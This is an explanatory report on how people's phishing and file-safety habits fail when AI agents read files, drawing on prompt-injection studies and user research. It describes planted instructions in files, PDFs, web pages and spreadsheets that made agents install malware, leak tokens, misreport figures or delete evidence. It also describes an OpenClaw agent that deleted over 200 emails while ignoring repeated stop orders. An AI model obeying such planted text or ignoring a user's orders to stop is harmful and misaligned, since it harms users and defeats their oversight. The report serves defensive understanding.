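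Wash argues that most people mainly struggle to remember that phishing might explain what they have noticed, since many genuine emails are strange too. If he is right, a habit of asking whether an odd message could be fake would help more than a longer list of warning signs. But both the expert interviews and the 2020 survey focused on emails that people had recognised as suspicious, so they provide much less evidence about emails that nobody questioned than about how people successfully detect phishing.

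Some attacks give the recipient little to notice. In "lateral phishing", an attacker takes over an employee's account and uses it to write to other people. The sender's address is real, so a recipient who checks only the address would find nothing wrong, and the attacker can draw on earlier correspondence. The repository entry for *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* summarises the first large-scale study of these attacks, which found hundreds of lateral phishing messages among 113 million emails from employees of 92 organisations, making them rare in ordinary work email.

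The main cues, and the ways in which they failed people who opened files and links themselves, are as follows:

| Cue | What it can indicate | When it misled people |
|---|---|---|
| File extension | Which program will normally open the file | Some finders of USB drives thought ".html" files were safer |
| Label on a USB drive | Who might own it | Finders opened files on 50% of drives marked "confidential", although anyone could have written the label |
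| Security of one's own computer | Some protection against known threats | Some finders relied on it when they opened files from a stranger |
| Familiar sender | Who probably wrote the message | 72% responded to phishing that appeared to come from a friend |
| Expected message | Whether it fits the recipient's work and recent dealings | People accepted well-made fakes because companies often write to their customers |
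| Spelling and grammar | Carelessness, which is common in some phishing | A badly written fraud alert was genuine; a fake can be free of mistakes |
| Company name in a web address | Who controls the site, if the name is in the domain | People were right about only 1.2 of 6 addresses when the name was in the subdomain |
| Professional design | That someone put work into the original page | A copied bank page fooled 20 of 22 people; 77% rejected a plain but genuine page |
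| Endorsement logo | Another organisation's approval, if the logo is genuine | Six people clicked a logo on the fake bank page and saw a certificate for the real bank |

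## Which of these judgements fail when an agent does the reading?

An agent that sorts a Downloads folder may open every file in it, so the bookkeeper no longer decides whether to open each one. When choosing which folder to connect, they may still rely on old rules: documents are harmless, looking at a file is harmless, the page shows what the file says, familiar files are safe, and a small firm has nothing worth stealing. These rules had good reasons behind them, but tests of agents show where some of those reasons no longer apply. The tests don't measure how many people still rely on the rules.

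### "Only programs are dangerous"

A program can do damage as soon as someone starts it, while a document normally has to exploit a flaw in other software first. Operating systems also treat the two differently and won't run a program from the internet until the user approves it. So a bookkeeper who opened invoices freely but avoided unknown programs was following a sensible rule.

An agent may obey the text of a document, so the document can cause an action without exploiting any such flaw. The clearest evidence concerns instruction files, which are plain text files that programmers keep in a project's folder to give an agent standing instructions, such as how to test the code. The agent reads them when it starts work there. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of prompt injection through files that agents use as memory, classes automatically loaded files as high-risk because their text enters the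 agent's context whether or not the agent considers it relevant.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a file in a customer's Downloads folder. It looked like ordinary engineering notes, but one section told OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, to install malicious software. The company, which sells monitoring for agents, says it stopped the installation before any code ran. When its researchers tested the file on an isolated machine, Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts, according to *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026). The researchers also wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, and that agent gave away the user's login token (a digital key that keeps someone signed in) about half the time.

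The text file therefore acted somewhat like a program. It got software installed and changed Codex's settings so that later sessions would run the attacker's command in any folder. But unlike a program, text has an effect only if the model follows it. Markovic reports that a short request to install the package fails, while the real file's length and dull tone helped it succeed.

David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever Security demonstrated that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, but this may not be what happened. Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow such downloads by default and show a notification, while Brave asks first. For the file to take effect, the user must also start an agent in that folder. Forever Security says about half of its customers run programming agents in Downloads, but David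 could not check this figure.

For the bookkeeper, an add-on is a closer parallel to an instruction file than an invoice is. A skill for processing invoices may consist mostly of written instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. The bookkeeper could open it, find several pages of bland guidance and conclude that it is harmless because it is only text. But the agent may give that text more weight than anything in an invoice. This is an inference from the tests on Codex and Claude Code, which are tools for programmers.

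Unknown programs are still dangerous when an agent runs them. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on finance, law and consulting tasks in simulated workplaces. When the user asked the agent to run a script that an attacker had secretly supplied or replaced, the attacks succeeded in 73% to 84% of runs on average, depending on the type of attack. In other tests, the attacker planted a script that the user had not mentioned. GPT-5.6 Terra ran it and caused the harm in one of 15 runs, but in nine of 15 when the attacker added a text file telling agents to use the script. The file also made the attack more successful against Kimi K3, but DeepSeek V4 Flash resisted the attack with or without it.

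### "Looking is harmless if nothing runs"

People could usually assume that reading a document would do nothing to their computer, even if the text asked for their passwords. That assumption fails when an agent does the reading, because the text can affect what the agent does next without containing any code.

An AI agent can read text on a web page that a visitor can't see. In a small test reported in *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) published a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI systems, five of them invisible to a visitor. One instruction was to email private configuration files to an outside address, and another was to tell the user that the £52 subscription was free. The software did not extract the parts of the page that contained two of the instructions, but the other four reached the model as ordinary text.

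Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, once through an agent that could write files, run commands and send email. Each time the system gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and obeyed none of them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none. This was one author's test of one home system, so it shows that an agent can read such instructions safely but not how often agents do so.

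In larger tests, some models also read planted instructions without obeying them. Yang and colleagues put such instructions in files, emails, chats and calendars. Claude Sonnet 5 read them in 83% of 30 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 80%, and neither carried out any of the attacks. GLM 5.3 Flash read them in 97% of runs and carried out the attack in 67%. So the choice of model can matter more than whether the agent reads the instructions.

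In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks succeeded against all 13 models. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% by model. Participants could see the whole conversation, which would help an attacker, but they also had to conceal the attack to succeed. *INFUSE* (2026), which covered 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, found that agents rarely refused explicitly. Saxton's clear list of untrusted instructions may therefore be unusual, and a user who sees no warning cannot assume that the agent found nothing suspicious.

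### "I can see what the file says"

Before agents, this rule usually held because the person who checked a document and the person who acted on it saw the same page. It fails if a model receives different text from what the person sees, which researchers have shown can happen with PDFs, web pages and Office files.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Each version showed five problems and an optional challenge, but the second also contained a sixth problem in text that only software could read. Howard asked for a complete answer sheet and didn't mention the hidden text. Both assistants solved the sixth problem when given the second version, and neither added a sixth problem when given the first.

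The assistants followed only some of the hidden text. Both ignored its requests to identify the model and to provide a cryptographic signature. Both also disclosed in their answer sheets that the sixth problem was not on the printed quiz, and Codex even wrote that it treated notes aimed at AI as content rather than instructions. Howard recorded only one run per assistant for each version, so this single-author test cannot provide a failure rate.

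An agent may be worse at rejecting instructions that resemble its assigned work, which could explain the results of the two small tests. An order to email configuration files is out of place on a page about bins, while another equation looks like part of an algebra quiz. If this is right, a line with new bank details for a supplier could be more dangerous to the bookkeeper than a demand for passwords, because invoices normally contain bank details.

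The larger study offers some support for this. Yang and colleagues describe agents that questioned an injected instruction but then accepted its work-related excuse. When the researchers tailored the planted files to the task, three of four models carried out the attack somewhat more often and the fourth slightly less often. With 20 runs per model and condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

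An attacker may not need to hide an instruction in a file to mislead an agent. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, made Office documents that presented different facts to people and to software that extracts text. In one spreadsheet, a display setting made a cell containing 1,000,000 appear as a budget total of $1,000. Li gave five such documents to four chat assistants and four programming agents, ten times each, with ordinary requests such as "Summarize this file". In 64% of the 400 trials, the system repeated the false reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

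| What a person sees | What the model may read | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A budget total of $1,000 | A total of 1,000,000 | 88% |
| No claim of security certification | A claim that the company has one | 65% |
| "Authorized" | "Unauthorized" | 61% |
| A pressure limit in the footer | No pressure limit | 58% |
| "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |

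The result depended heavily on how each product read the file. The attacks misled the Claude chat assistant in 80% of trials but Claude Code in only 24%, because Claude Code often inspected the file's internal parts instead of relying on simple text extraction. In a separate experiment, Li gave the extracted text directly to three recent models, and all of them repeated the false reading every time because the text lacked the information they needed to correct it. One checked the inflated total against the individual amounts, which the extraction had also inflated, and concluded that the sum was right.

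People and agents can also see different content in ordinary files. In a sample of files from government collections and public data portals, Li found that 7% of spreadsheets displayed a value materially different from the stored one, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text and 71% of presentations had speaker notes. These features are usually innocent, so software cannot simply reject every file that has them. Li did not measure how often they cause mistakes, and a small firm's files may differ from public ones.

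The bookkeeper's invoices are more likely to be PDFs, which have a similar weakness. A PDF stores the shapes to draw separately from the characters that software extracts for searching or copying. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes 25 ways to make the extracted text differ from the visible text, and reports tests of seven commercial AI services in March 2026. Each service was vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of them. In some cases, all the text was visible but the software extracted different words, so a filter that looks for hidden text would find nothing. When the researchers removed the tricks from the same documents, none of 1,260 runs produced the false answers.

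### "It came from someone I know, or it was already in my folder"

People had reason to trust a file they had saved themselves, especially if they had opened it before without trouble. They could also judge a known sender by past dealings, although attackers could forge a name or take over an account. An agent may search a folder for anything relevant, including files the user has never opened or that someone else put there.

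The simulated workplaces in *APEX-Harm* contained 115 to 328 files per task. The attacker was a simulated coworker who could add files to shared folders but could not use the victim's accounts. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the attack succeeded in 50% of runs when the attacker's instructions were in a new file named after the task, and in none when they were hidden in an existing file. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rates were 75% and 10%. The agents were also more likely to read the new file, presumably because its name looked relevant. A person who knew the folder might have wondered where the new file came from.

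Agents were also more careful about strangers than about coworkers. They often refused to send confidential information outside the organisation but agreed to put it in a shared folder or calendar, where a coworker without permission could read it.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) compared attacks in a file on the agent's own machine with attacks in email. It tested OpenClaw, an agent with access to mail, chat and files, using five models. The same ten attack techniques, each with five goals, succeeded more often in the local file than in email with four of the models. The difference was largest with GLM-5, where 50% of attacks succeeded in the file and 6% in email. However, the local file was a to-do list, which an agent might expect to contain instructions, so the result may not apply to an invoice.

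Attacks in group chats succeeded every time, with all five models. Zhao and colleagues found that OpenClaw passed group members' messages to the model with the same label as its owner's requests, so the model could mistake a stranger in the group for the owner. This was a problem with OpenClaw's design, and another agent could label the messages differently.

These studies show that a file's location does not make it safe for an agent. The evidence about familiar senders is less direct, because none of these tests compared real acquaintances with strangers. Still, an honest supplier could forward a document or reuse a template without knowing that it contains hidden text, so the file could be unsafe even if the bookkeeper is right to trust the supplier.

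### "Nothing I have is worth stealing"

This belief never protected anyone from botnets, but it made some sense about attackers who choose victims by wealth. An agent gives attackers another reason to target someone, because it can act with the user's accounts and permissions.

In *LivePI*, the attackers' goals included forwarding a summary of private emails, turning off a firewall and transferring cryptocurrency from a test wallet. Across all goals and channels, between 10.7% and 29.6% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues also included attacks on information that did not exist until the agent did its work, such as a confidential company valuation. A user who checked a folder for valuable files before connecting it would not spot that risk.

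The agent's summary shows whom the firm owes and how much, even if the bookkeeper keeps no secrets in Downloads. Given the agent's access, an email from the bookkeeper's account could also plausibly persuade the owner to pay the wrong person. The tests show that agents can give away information or move money, but not how often real attackers target small firms.

### Which old rules still help?

Asking whether a message was expected is still useful, but an agent may have only the files and the request, while the bookkeeper knows which suppliers the firm uses and whether it owes them money. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, argues that people use context and past relationships to judge requests, and pause when something feels wrong. Some recent models have resisted planted instructions well, so the essay is too sweeping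 when it describes language models as far more gullible than people. Even so, a model that resists planted instructions may still lack the information needed to recognise that a supplier's invoice is unusual.

This rule helps only if the unexpected item reaches the bookkeeper. When people handled their own mail, they saw the strange message itself. An agent might file it away or summarize it in one line, leaving out the details that would have made the bookkeeper suspicious.

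Urgent requests for money also deserve as much suspicion as before, whether they arrive in an email or in an agent's summary of one. The bookkeeper can call the supplier on a number they already have. This works whether the attacker deceived the bookkeeper or the agent, because the call does not depend on the document. It does not help if the agent can pay without anyone seeing the request.

### What can the agent do after reading it?

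When an agent reads a file, it is more useful to ask what the agent can do afterwards than whether the file is safe to open, because opening it is no longer the risky step. Saxton recommends finding the part of a system that reads untrusted text, listing what it can do, and asking where limits on those actions are enforced. In Saxton's own system, once an agent has read a web page, a separate program prevents it from writing, sending or executing anything for the rest of that run. The model ignored the hidden instructions even without this protection, but Saxton does not rely on that, because nothing enforces the model's refusal.

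The bookkeeper can ask the same question without writing any software. To sort invoices and prepare a summary, the agent has to read PDFs, move files and write a document. It does not need to send email, because the bookkeeper can send the summary. If the agent has no access to the mail account, an instruction in an invoice cannot make it send a message from that account, however convincing the wording. The agent could still misplace or overwrite files in the connected folder, so giving it copies of the invoices would be safer than giving it the only originals.

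Limiting the agent's tools does not prevent it from misreading an amount or repeating false bank details. Li considers this risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output. That could easily happen here if the bookkeeper has looked at the invoices but the owner pays from the summary. Before the firm pays, someone needs to compare the amounts with the invoices as they appear on screen, and the bank details with those already on record.

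## What do people believe an agent can see, keep and do?

A user can limit what an agent does only if they know what it can access. Few studies have asked people without technical training what they think an agent can access. The best evidence on lay users concerns chatbots, while studies of agents have mostly relied on students, experienced users and people who post about agents online.

### What an agent sees

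*PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 15 people in China about agents that operate websites and programs through the screen. All of them knew at least one such agent, and 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate, so they were not lay users. Even so, many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or passed on to other companies. They had not read the privacy policies, and one reported having neither the time nor the expertise to judge them.

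Participants worried most about screenshots, which can include names, messages and account details unrelated to the task. Closing private windows first would help, but some web agents also read a page's code. Zhang and colleagues point out that this code can contain sensitive information that the page does not display.

Whether an agent can collect company files stored on a laptop depends on the product. An agent confined to a browser normally can't open those files, while Claude Cowork can if the user connects the folder they are in. People who learn what one agent can see may therefore be wrong about another. The researchers considered some of the participants' beliefs mistaken, such as the belief that agents could collect these files, but that belief is correct for some products.

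The precautions participants described also varied in usefulness. One participant replaced the names of people and organisations in work documents with codes and restored them afterwards, so the agent never received the real names. Another used private browsing, which can keep an agent away from saved logins and browsing history but not from the page it is working on.

Some people don't understand that the agent is operating a computer. In the usability study *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), several users were confused about what "computer use" meant and how it worked. When they asked OpenAI's agent Operator to make slides, it repeatedly told them to take over and sign in to Google Slides, which they had not expected.

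### Where files go and what companies keep

People who save a document on their own computer can usually assume that it stays there unless they send it or back it up online. They can't assume this about files that Claude Cowork opens, because the agent works on Anthropic's servers, which the company says also process those files. Since 6 October 2026, this has also applied to new tasks that individual subscribers start on a desktop computer, though tasks they started on the computer before then still run on it.

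The user sees little sign of this. The folder stays where it was, and the agent can reach it only while the desktop app is open, so the user could think the app does the work. When a session ends, Anthropic removes the temporary environment in which the task ran, but a session in the Chrome side panel remains in the user's history. The company also advises people not to give the agent sensitive local files such as financial documents, which is difficult advice to follow for a bookkeeper who wants help with invoices.

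Researchers do not appear to have asked users of AI agents that handle files where they think their files go. The closest evidence is a survey of 354 adults in the United States by Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*. All participants used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month, and only 14.7% had a technical background. Each rated four of nine privacy controls that the researchers had found in chatbot apps.

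One of these controls, "local-only processing", lets users choose whether the AI runs on their own device or in the cloud. In their written answers, 33 people, roughly a fifth of those who saw it, misunderstood it or were unsure what it meant. One thought it let them continue a conversation on another device, another thought it made the chatbot faster, and another thought it controlled whether the AI could use "cloud-based knowledge". Participants had just read a definition, and the researchers had excluded anyone who failed two or more comprehension checks, so confusion may be more common among ordinary users.

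Participants also had trouble with training opt-outs, which let users stop a company from using their conversations to train its models. Some didn't know whether training would change only their own chatbot or everyone's. Of the nine controls, this one did least to make people feel protected. Kwesi and colleagues suggest that it alerted many participants to a use of their data they hadn't considered.

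People preferred being able to delete a conversation or an account, which is easier to picture. But 59 participants (16.7%) doubted that any control would protect them. The study used imagined conversations about personal problems, so people may feel differently about work files. Still, it shows that a useful privacy setting can put people off if they don't understand it.

In a UK survey, 53.8% of people who used chatbots at least weekly did not know whether companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that companies did not. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out. These figures come from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), which screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 who used chatbots that often. They were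 members of the general public, although about 70% had a degree.

Many respondents had already given chatbots some of the access that agents need. Among people who used a chatbot at work, 23.6% had connected it to another program, most often office software, a calendar or email, and 39.3% had given it material they had not created themselves. Twelve per cent had done both at work, and 8.3% had done both in their leisure time. This combination can meet both conditions for a harmful prompt injection, but the survey did not establish whether people had done both in the same conversation, or whether the chatbot could take harmful actions in the connected program.

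People who considered themselves good with technology were no more or less likely to do these things. At work, the only significant predictor of connecting a program was whether the employer allowed chatbots. The survey predates products such as Claude Cowork, so it can't show how many people now give an agent this access.

### What people want to approve

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 73,093 Reddit posts and comments about using OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts, which date from late January to late April 2026. Some posters discussed network settings in detail, while at least one had no coding knowledge. Because these people chose to install OpenClaw and write about it, they are probably more technical and more enthusiastic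 than most lay users.

When these users wrote about risk, they described the access they had granted more than any harm they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another installed the agent on a rented server to keep it away from their files. They thought they settled the risk at set-up, when they chose which files, accounts and networks the agent could reach.

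The evidence for this pattern is limited because the researchers read only 20 excerpts from the 719 posts in the relevant category to find out how people described risk. Also, only 2.3% of the posts that mentioned a consequence of using the agent were mainly about actual or expected harm.

Other users kept giving the agent more access. One was working on "getting mine a phone number, and access to a debit card". Someone who considers the risk only at set-up may not think about it again when they later add a payment card.

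What people will allow also depends on the purpose. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked participants to imagine training a future personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with which app. Many would share their location, for example, with one app but not with another. The participants were 203 adults in the United States, according to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the data. The released data do not record technical training, so it is unclear how many participants were lay users.

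Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, observed people as they used an agent. They gave 20 computer science undergraduates five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, using realistic but invented documents and a test email account. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience with agents, so they were beginners at delegating but not lay users. After each task, they rated the agent on several five-point scales:

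| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Trust was lowest for the email task, and the wish for approval was by far the highest. Pochampally and colleagues think this is because an email reaches another person and can't be taken back. High stakes alone don't explain the result, since submitting the wrong assignment could be more serious. In that task, though, the students could check the agent's choice before submitting anything. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a weaker result. With only one email task, the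 study can't separate these explanations.

All 20 students identified the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task, even though they had been told to have the agent send the message. One admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that people are unhappy that the agent acted without their approval, even if they think it did the job well.

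Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file. Saving the file was overreach, an action that the assigned task did not call for, whereas sending the email was part of the task. The students objected to both, which suggests that they expected to approve the last step even when they had asked for it.

The bookkeeper might have the same expectation when asking an agent to email the owner a summary. But that email shouldn't trigger the automated check in Auto mode, because the bookkeeper asked for it. To read the summary first, the bookkeeper needs to ask for a draft or require approval before the agent sends anything.

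### What an instruction does

A user who wants to approve every action can tell the agent to ask first. Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, did this with OpenClaw in February 2026. According to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), she told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well in a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent began deleting messages without asking.

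Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, and that she told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. The agent carried on, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

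Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said the agent lost her original instruction as a result. If she is right, the instruction was no longer in the text that the model received, so the agent did not decide to disobey her.

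*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so it could not have revealed the problem. This was one incident, explained by the person it happened to, but it shows that even an AI safety researcher can rely too much on an instruction that has worked before.

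An instruction such as "ask before deleting" is a request to the model, and it works only if the text is still in the model's context, the model interprets it as the user meant it, and nothing else in the context leads the model to act differently. An enforced limit works outside the model, in the software that carries out its tool calls. The model can still try to delete an email, but the software blocks the deletion or holds it until the user approves, regardless of what is in the model's context.

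An instruction to an agent and a block on its tools can look alike to a user. OpenClaw users can write rules in a text file called AGENTS.md, which goes into the model's context, and block tools in a settings file called openclaw.json. According to the third-party guide claw-stack, the agent "is expected to follow" the rules in AGENTS.md but cannot call a tool blocked in openclaw.json, whatever AGENTS.md contains. Someone who writes "never delete email" in AGENTS.md might reasonably think they have changed a setting.

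A May 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation states that, by default, the agent can run commands on its owner's computer without approval prompts. If Yue's installation worked the same way in February, her instruction may have been the only thing protecting her inbox. A November version, OpenClaw's *Security*, describes the defaults as "conservative", but an agent with the messaging tool can still send messages across conversations and chat services.

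TechBriefly reports that after the deletions, the agent saved a new rule in its memory not to make bulk changes to email without approval. The rule may last longer than an instruction in a chat, but the software would not stop the agent from breaking it.

For the bookkeeper using Claude Cowork, the options differ as follows:

| What the bookkeeper does | Type of protection | What could still go wrong |
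|---|---|---|
| Writes "ask me before sending anything" | Request | The model could lose, misunderstand or disregard the instruction |
| Sets the mail connector's sending tool to "Always ask" | Enforced limit on that tool | The bookkeeper could approve a bad email, or the agent could send one another way |
| Does not connect the mail account | No access through the connector | The agent could use the account through a browser or mail program it has permission to control |

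The last two rows show that an enforced limit on some actions does not restrict others. Anthropic warns that screen control bypasses the permission checks on other Cowork tools, so the user also has to consider whether an approved browser is signed in to the mail account.

Requests are still useful for things that settings can't express. The bookkeeper can ask the agent to leave disputed invoices out of the summary, but there is unlikely to be a setting for that. An enforced limit is safer when an action is hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of an invoice.

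People may also assume that a limit in one program applies to another. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the hypothetical example of a programmer who believes that an agent can't read files listed in ".gitignore". This list tells Git, a program that tracks changes to code, which files to leave out. An agent may still read those files and send their contents to the company that runs the model.

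### What software practitioners learn from the screen

Even people who build software for a living understand agents mainly through what they can see. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who used agents and a survey of another 115, none of them lay users. The interviewees relied on changed files, logs and the reasoning that the agent displayed. They were less sure how the agent decided what to do, when it would ask for permission or how the company used their data.

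One interviewee understood "only observable things". Another found it hard to tell what an agent had done from the final result alone. A third could not follow the sub-agents, which are additional agents that work on parts of a task, often at the same time. One interviewee had approved an action expecting one thing, but the agent did something else.

Almost half of the interviewees said they understood agents only partly or not at all. In the survey, 73.0% said they understood agents fully, and 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. These answers need not conflict, because someone can understand how an agent works and still distrust its reports. But the survey did not test anyone's knowledge, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand things.

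Practitioners also check agents in ways that may not help a lay user. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes themselves and 67.0% read its logs or displayed reasoning. The bookkeeper can open the sorted folders and look for missing invoices, but this would not show which other files the agent had read or whether it had sent anything.

Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds of access, though 61.7% would never let it see sensitive data. Read-only access prevents an agent from changing or deleting a file, but the model still receives the file's contents.

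## Do people notice when an agent has been misled?

An agent with read-only access to a folder can still copy false bank details from an invoice into a summary, and someone then has to notice the error. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how often people notice when an agent has been misled. They built HAT-Lab, a simulated workplace where people complete ordinary tasks with an AI agent that an attacker is misleading.

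### The HAT-Lab experiment

The researchers recruited 303 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person completed three of nine tasks without knowing the tasks contained attacks. In one task, participants chose the best job applicant from a set of CVs, and a hidden layer in one applicant's PDF contained instructions for the agent to exaggerate that person's qualifications. In another, hidden text made the agent report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely ill. In a third, a secretarial agent arranged a medical appointment and then a flight, and mentioned the traveller's recent heart surgery in the flight booking.

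The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that carried out the attacks in 98.9% of preliminary tests. Current models would probably resist more of them, but that matters less here because the experiment tested what people notice once an attack has worked.

Each participant saw one of three warnings:

- **One-time notice:** a general warning at the start, much like a cookie banner.
- **Constant reminder:** a small icon and warning beside every response from the agent.
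- **Interrupting alert:** a dialog box that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

The researchers then asked participants in a questionnaire whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By this measure, participants noticed 8.6% of the attacks with the one-time notice, 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert.

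Far fewer could describe what had gone wrong. Participants correctly identified the attack in 2.7% of cases with the one-time notice and apparently 17.2% with the alert. One passage of the paper describes these figures as noticing rates, but they don't match the noticing rates it gives elsewhere. Only 24% of the people who received the one-time notice confirmed seeing it.

### When an alert helps

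The alert made a large difference in some tasks and a small one in others:

| Task | What the attack made the agent do | Noticed with one-time notice | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Spell "University" as "Universität" | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer a question using web sources | Stop searching and invent its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choose a form of transport | Add $10 to a competitor's price | 7.9% | 15% |
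| Review and answer email | Send private details to the attacker, then delete the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much effort checking takes. People can spot a strange spelling by rereading a cover letter, but to spot a false price they have to look up the real one. In the email task, people may also have had little left to find, because the agent had deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. Earlier research on AI advice is consistent with this explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations reduce people's over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone.

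If the numbers in the paper's tables are right, only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people. The gap between 50% and 15% is probably real, but the exact figures could easily have been different.

The bookkeeper could easily act on an alert that a named supplier's bank details had changed, because the firm has the old details on record. If the alert warned only that the summary "may contain risky content", the bookkeeper would have to check every line. But the software could give the specific alert only if it recognised the suspicious detail. The researchers already knew which details were suspicious because they had planted the attacks themselves.

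### Why a warning can increase trust

Some people trusted AI more after seeing the warnings. This was most common among participants who saw the reminder or the alert but noticed nothing wrong. One of them, an IT professional, wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People seem to have taken the warnings as a sign that someone had designed the system carefully and was watching for problems.

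This also casts doubt on one of the paper's recommendations. Li and colleagues argue that people welcome an interruption that protects them, and point out that participants with the alert found the experiment pleasant. But those in this group who missed every attack, whom the alert had failed to help, rated the experiment 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness on average, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed one.

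### Problems with the HAT-Lab figures

The paper gives two sets of group sizes for its 303 participants. The text describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results tables list 183 people with the one-time notice and 60 with each of the other warnings. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce sizes as uneven as those in the tables, so if the tables are right, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

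The headline figure also seems to count tasks, although the paper presents it as a share of participants. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but 47 of the 549 tasks they completed does. Elsewhere the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, which is still a minority but much larger than "8.6% of participants" suggests. Counted by task, the figures for the reminder and the alert are 36 and 45 out of 180, a difference that could be due to chance. Both differ much more from the one-time notice.

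Every task contained an attack, so the experiment could not measure false alarms, and a participant who answered "unsure" each time would have scored 100%. People might choose "unsure" just because they saw an alert, so the lower identification rates are a better guide to what they understood. The experiment also had no group without any warning.

The questionnaire may have alerted participants to the attacks. In the published example, a question about the cover letters reveals the manipulation and asks how severe it is. It is unclear from the paper whether participants saw such questions before starting their next task. If they did, they had good reason to distrust the next agent, and people without that hint might notice attacks even less often.

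It is unclear when participants rated the severity of the attacks, which also weakens the claim that people know when a task is risky but don't act on it. Participants rated the false depression score as the most severe attack (4.33 out of 5) but noticed only 7.3% of these attacks. If they gave the ratings after learning what the agent had done, the ratings don't show that they recognised the risk while working.

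The sample was far from typical of lay users. About 89% had at least a bachelor's degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and 87% used language models frequently or every day. It is unclear whether less experienced people would do worse. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed fewer attacks (4.6%) than those with less education (10.7%).

### From "is this safe?" to "is this done?"

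People who receive an unexpected email may ask whether it is safe, but Li and colleagues argue that people who have given an agent a job are more likely to ask whether the job is done. These users chose the agent, told it what to do and want the result, so they judge its output as a piece of work. HAT-Lab did not compare these two attitudes directly, but some participants described focusing on the task. One said they had missed the risk alerts because they were "more focused on solving problems".

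Psychologists studied a similar problem, automation bias, long before language models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. People can follow bad advice, as the bookkeeper would by paying into a false account listed in the summary. They can also miss a problem because the system did not point it out, such as an invoice that the agent left out.

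One explanation is that attention is limited. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey drew on studies of aviation, medicine and the military, and traced over-reliance to how people divide their attention. Someone who hands a task to an agent in order to do something else has less attention left for checking it.

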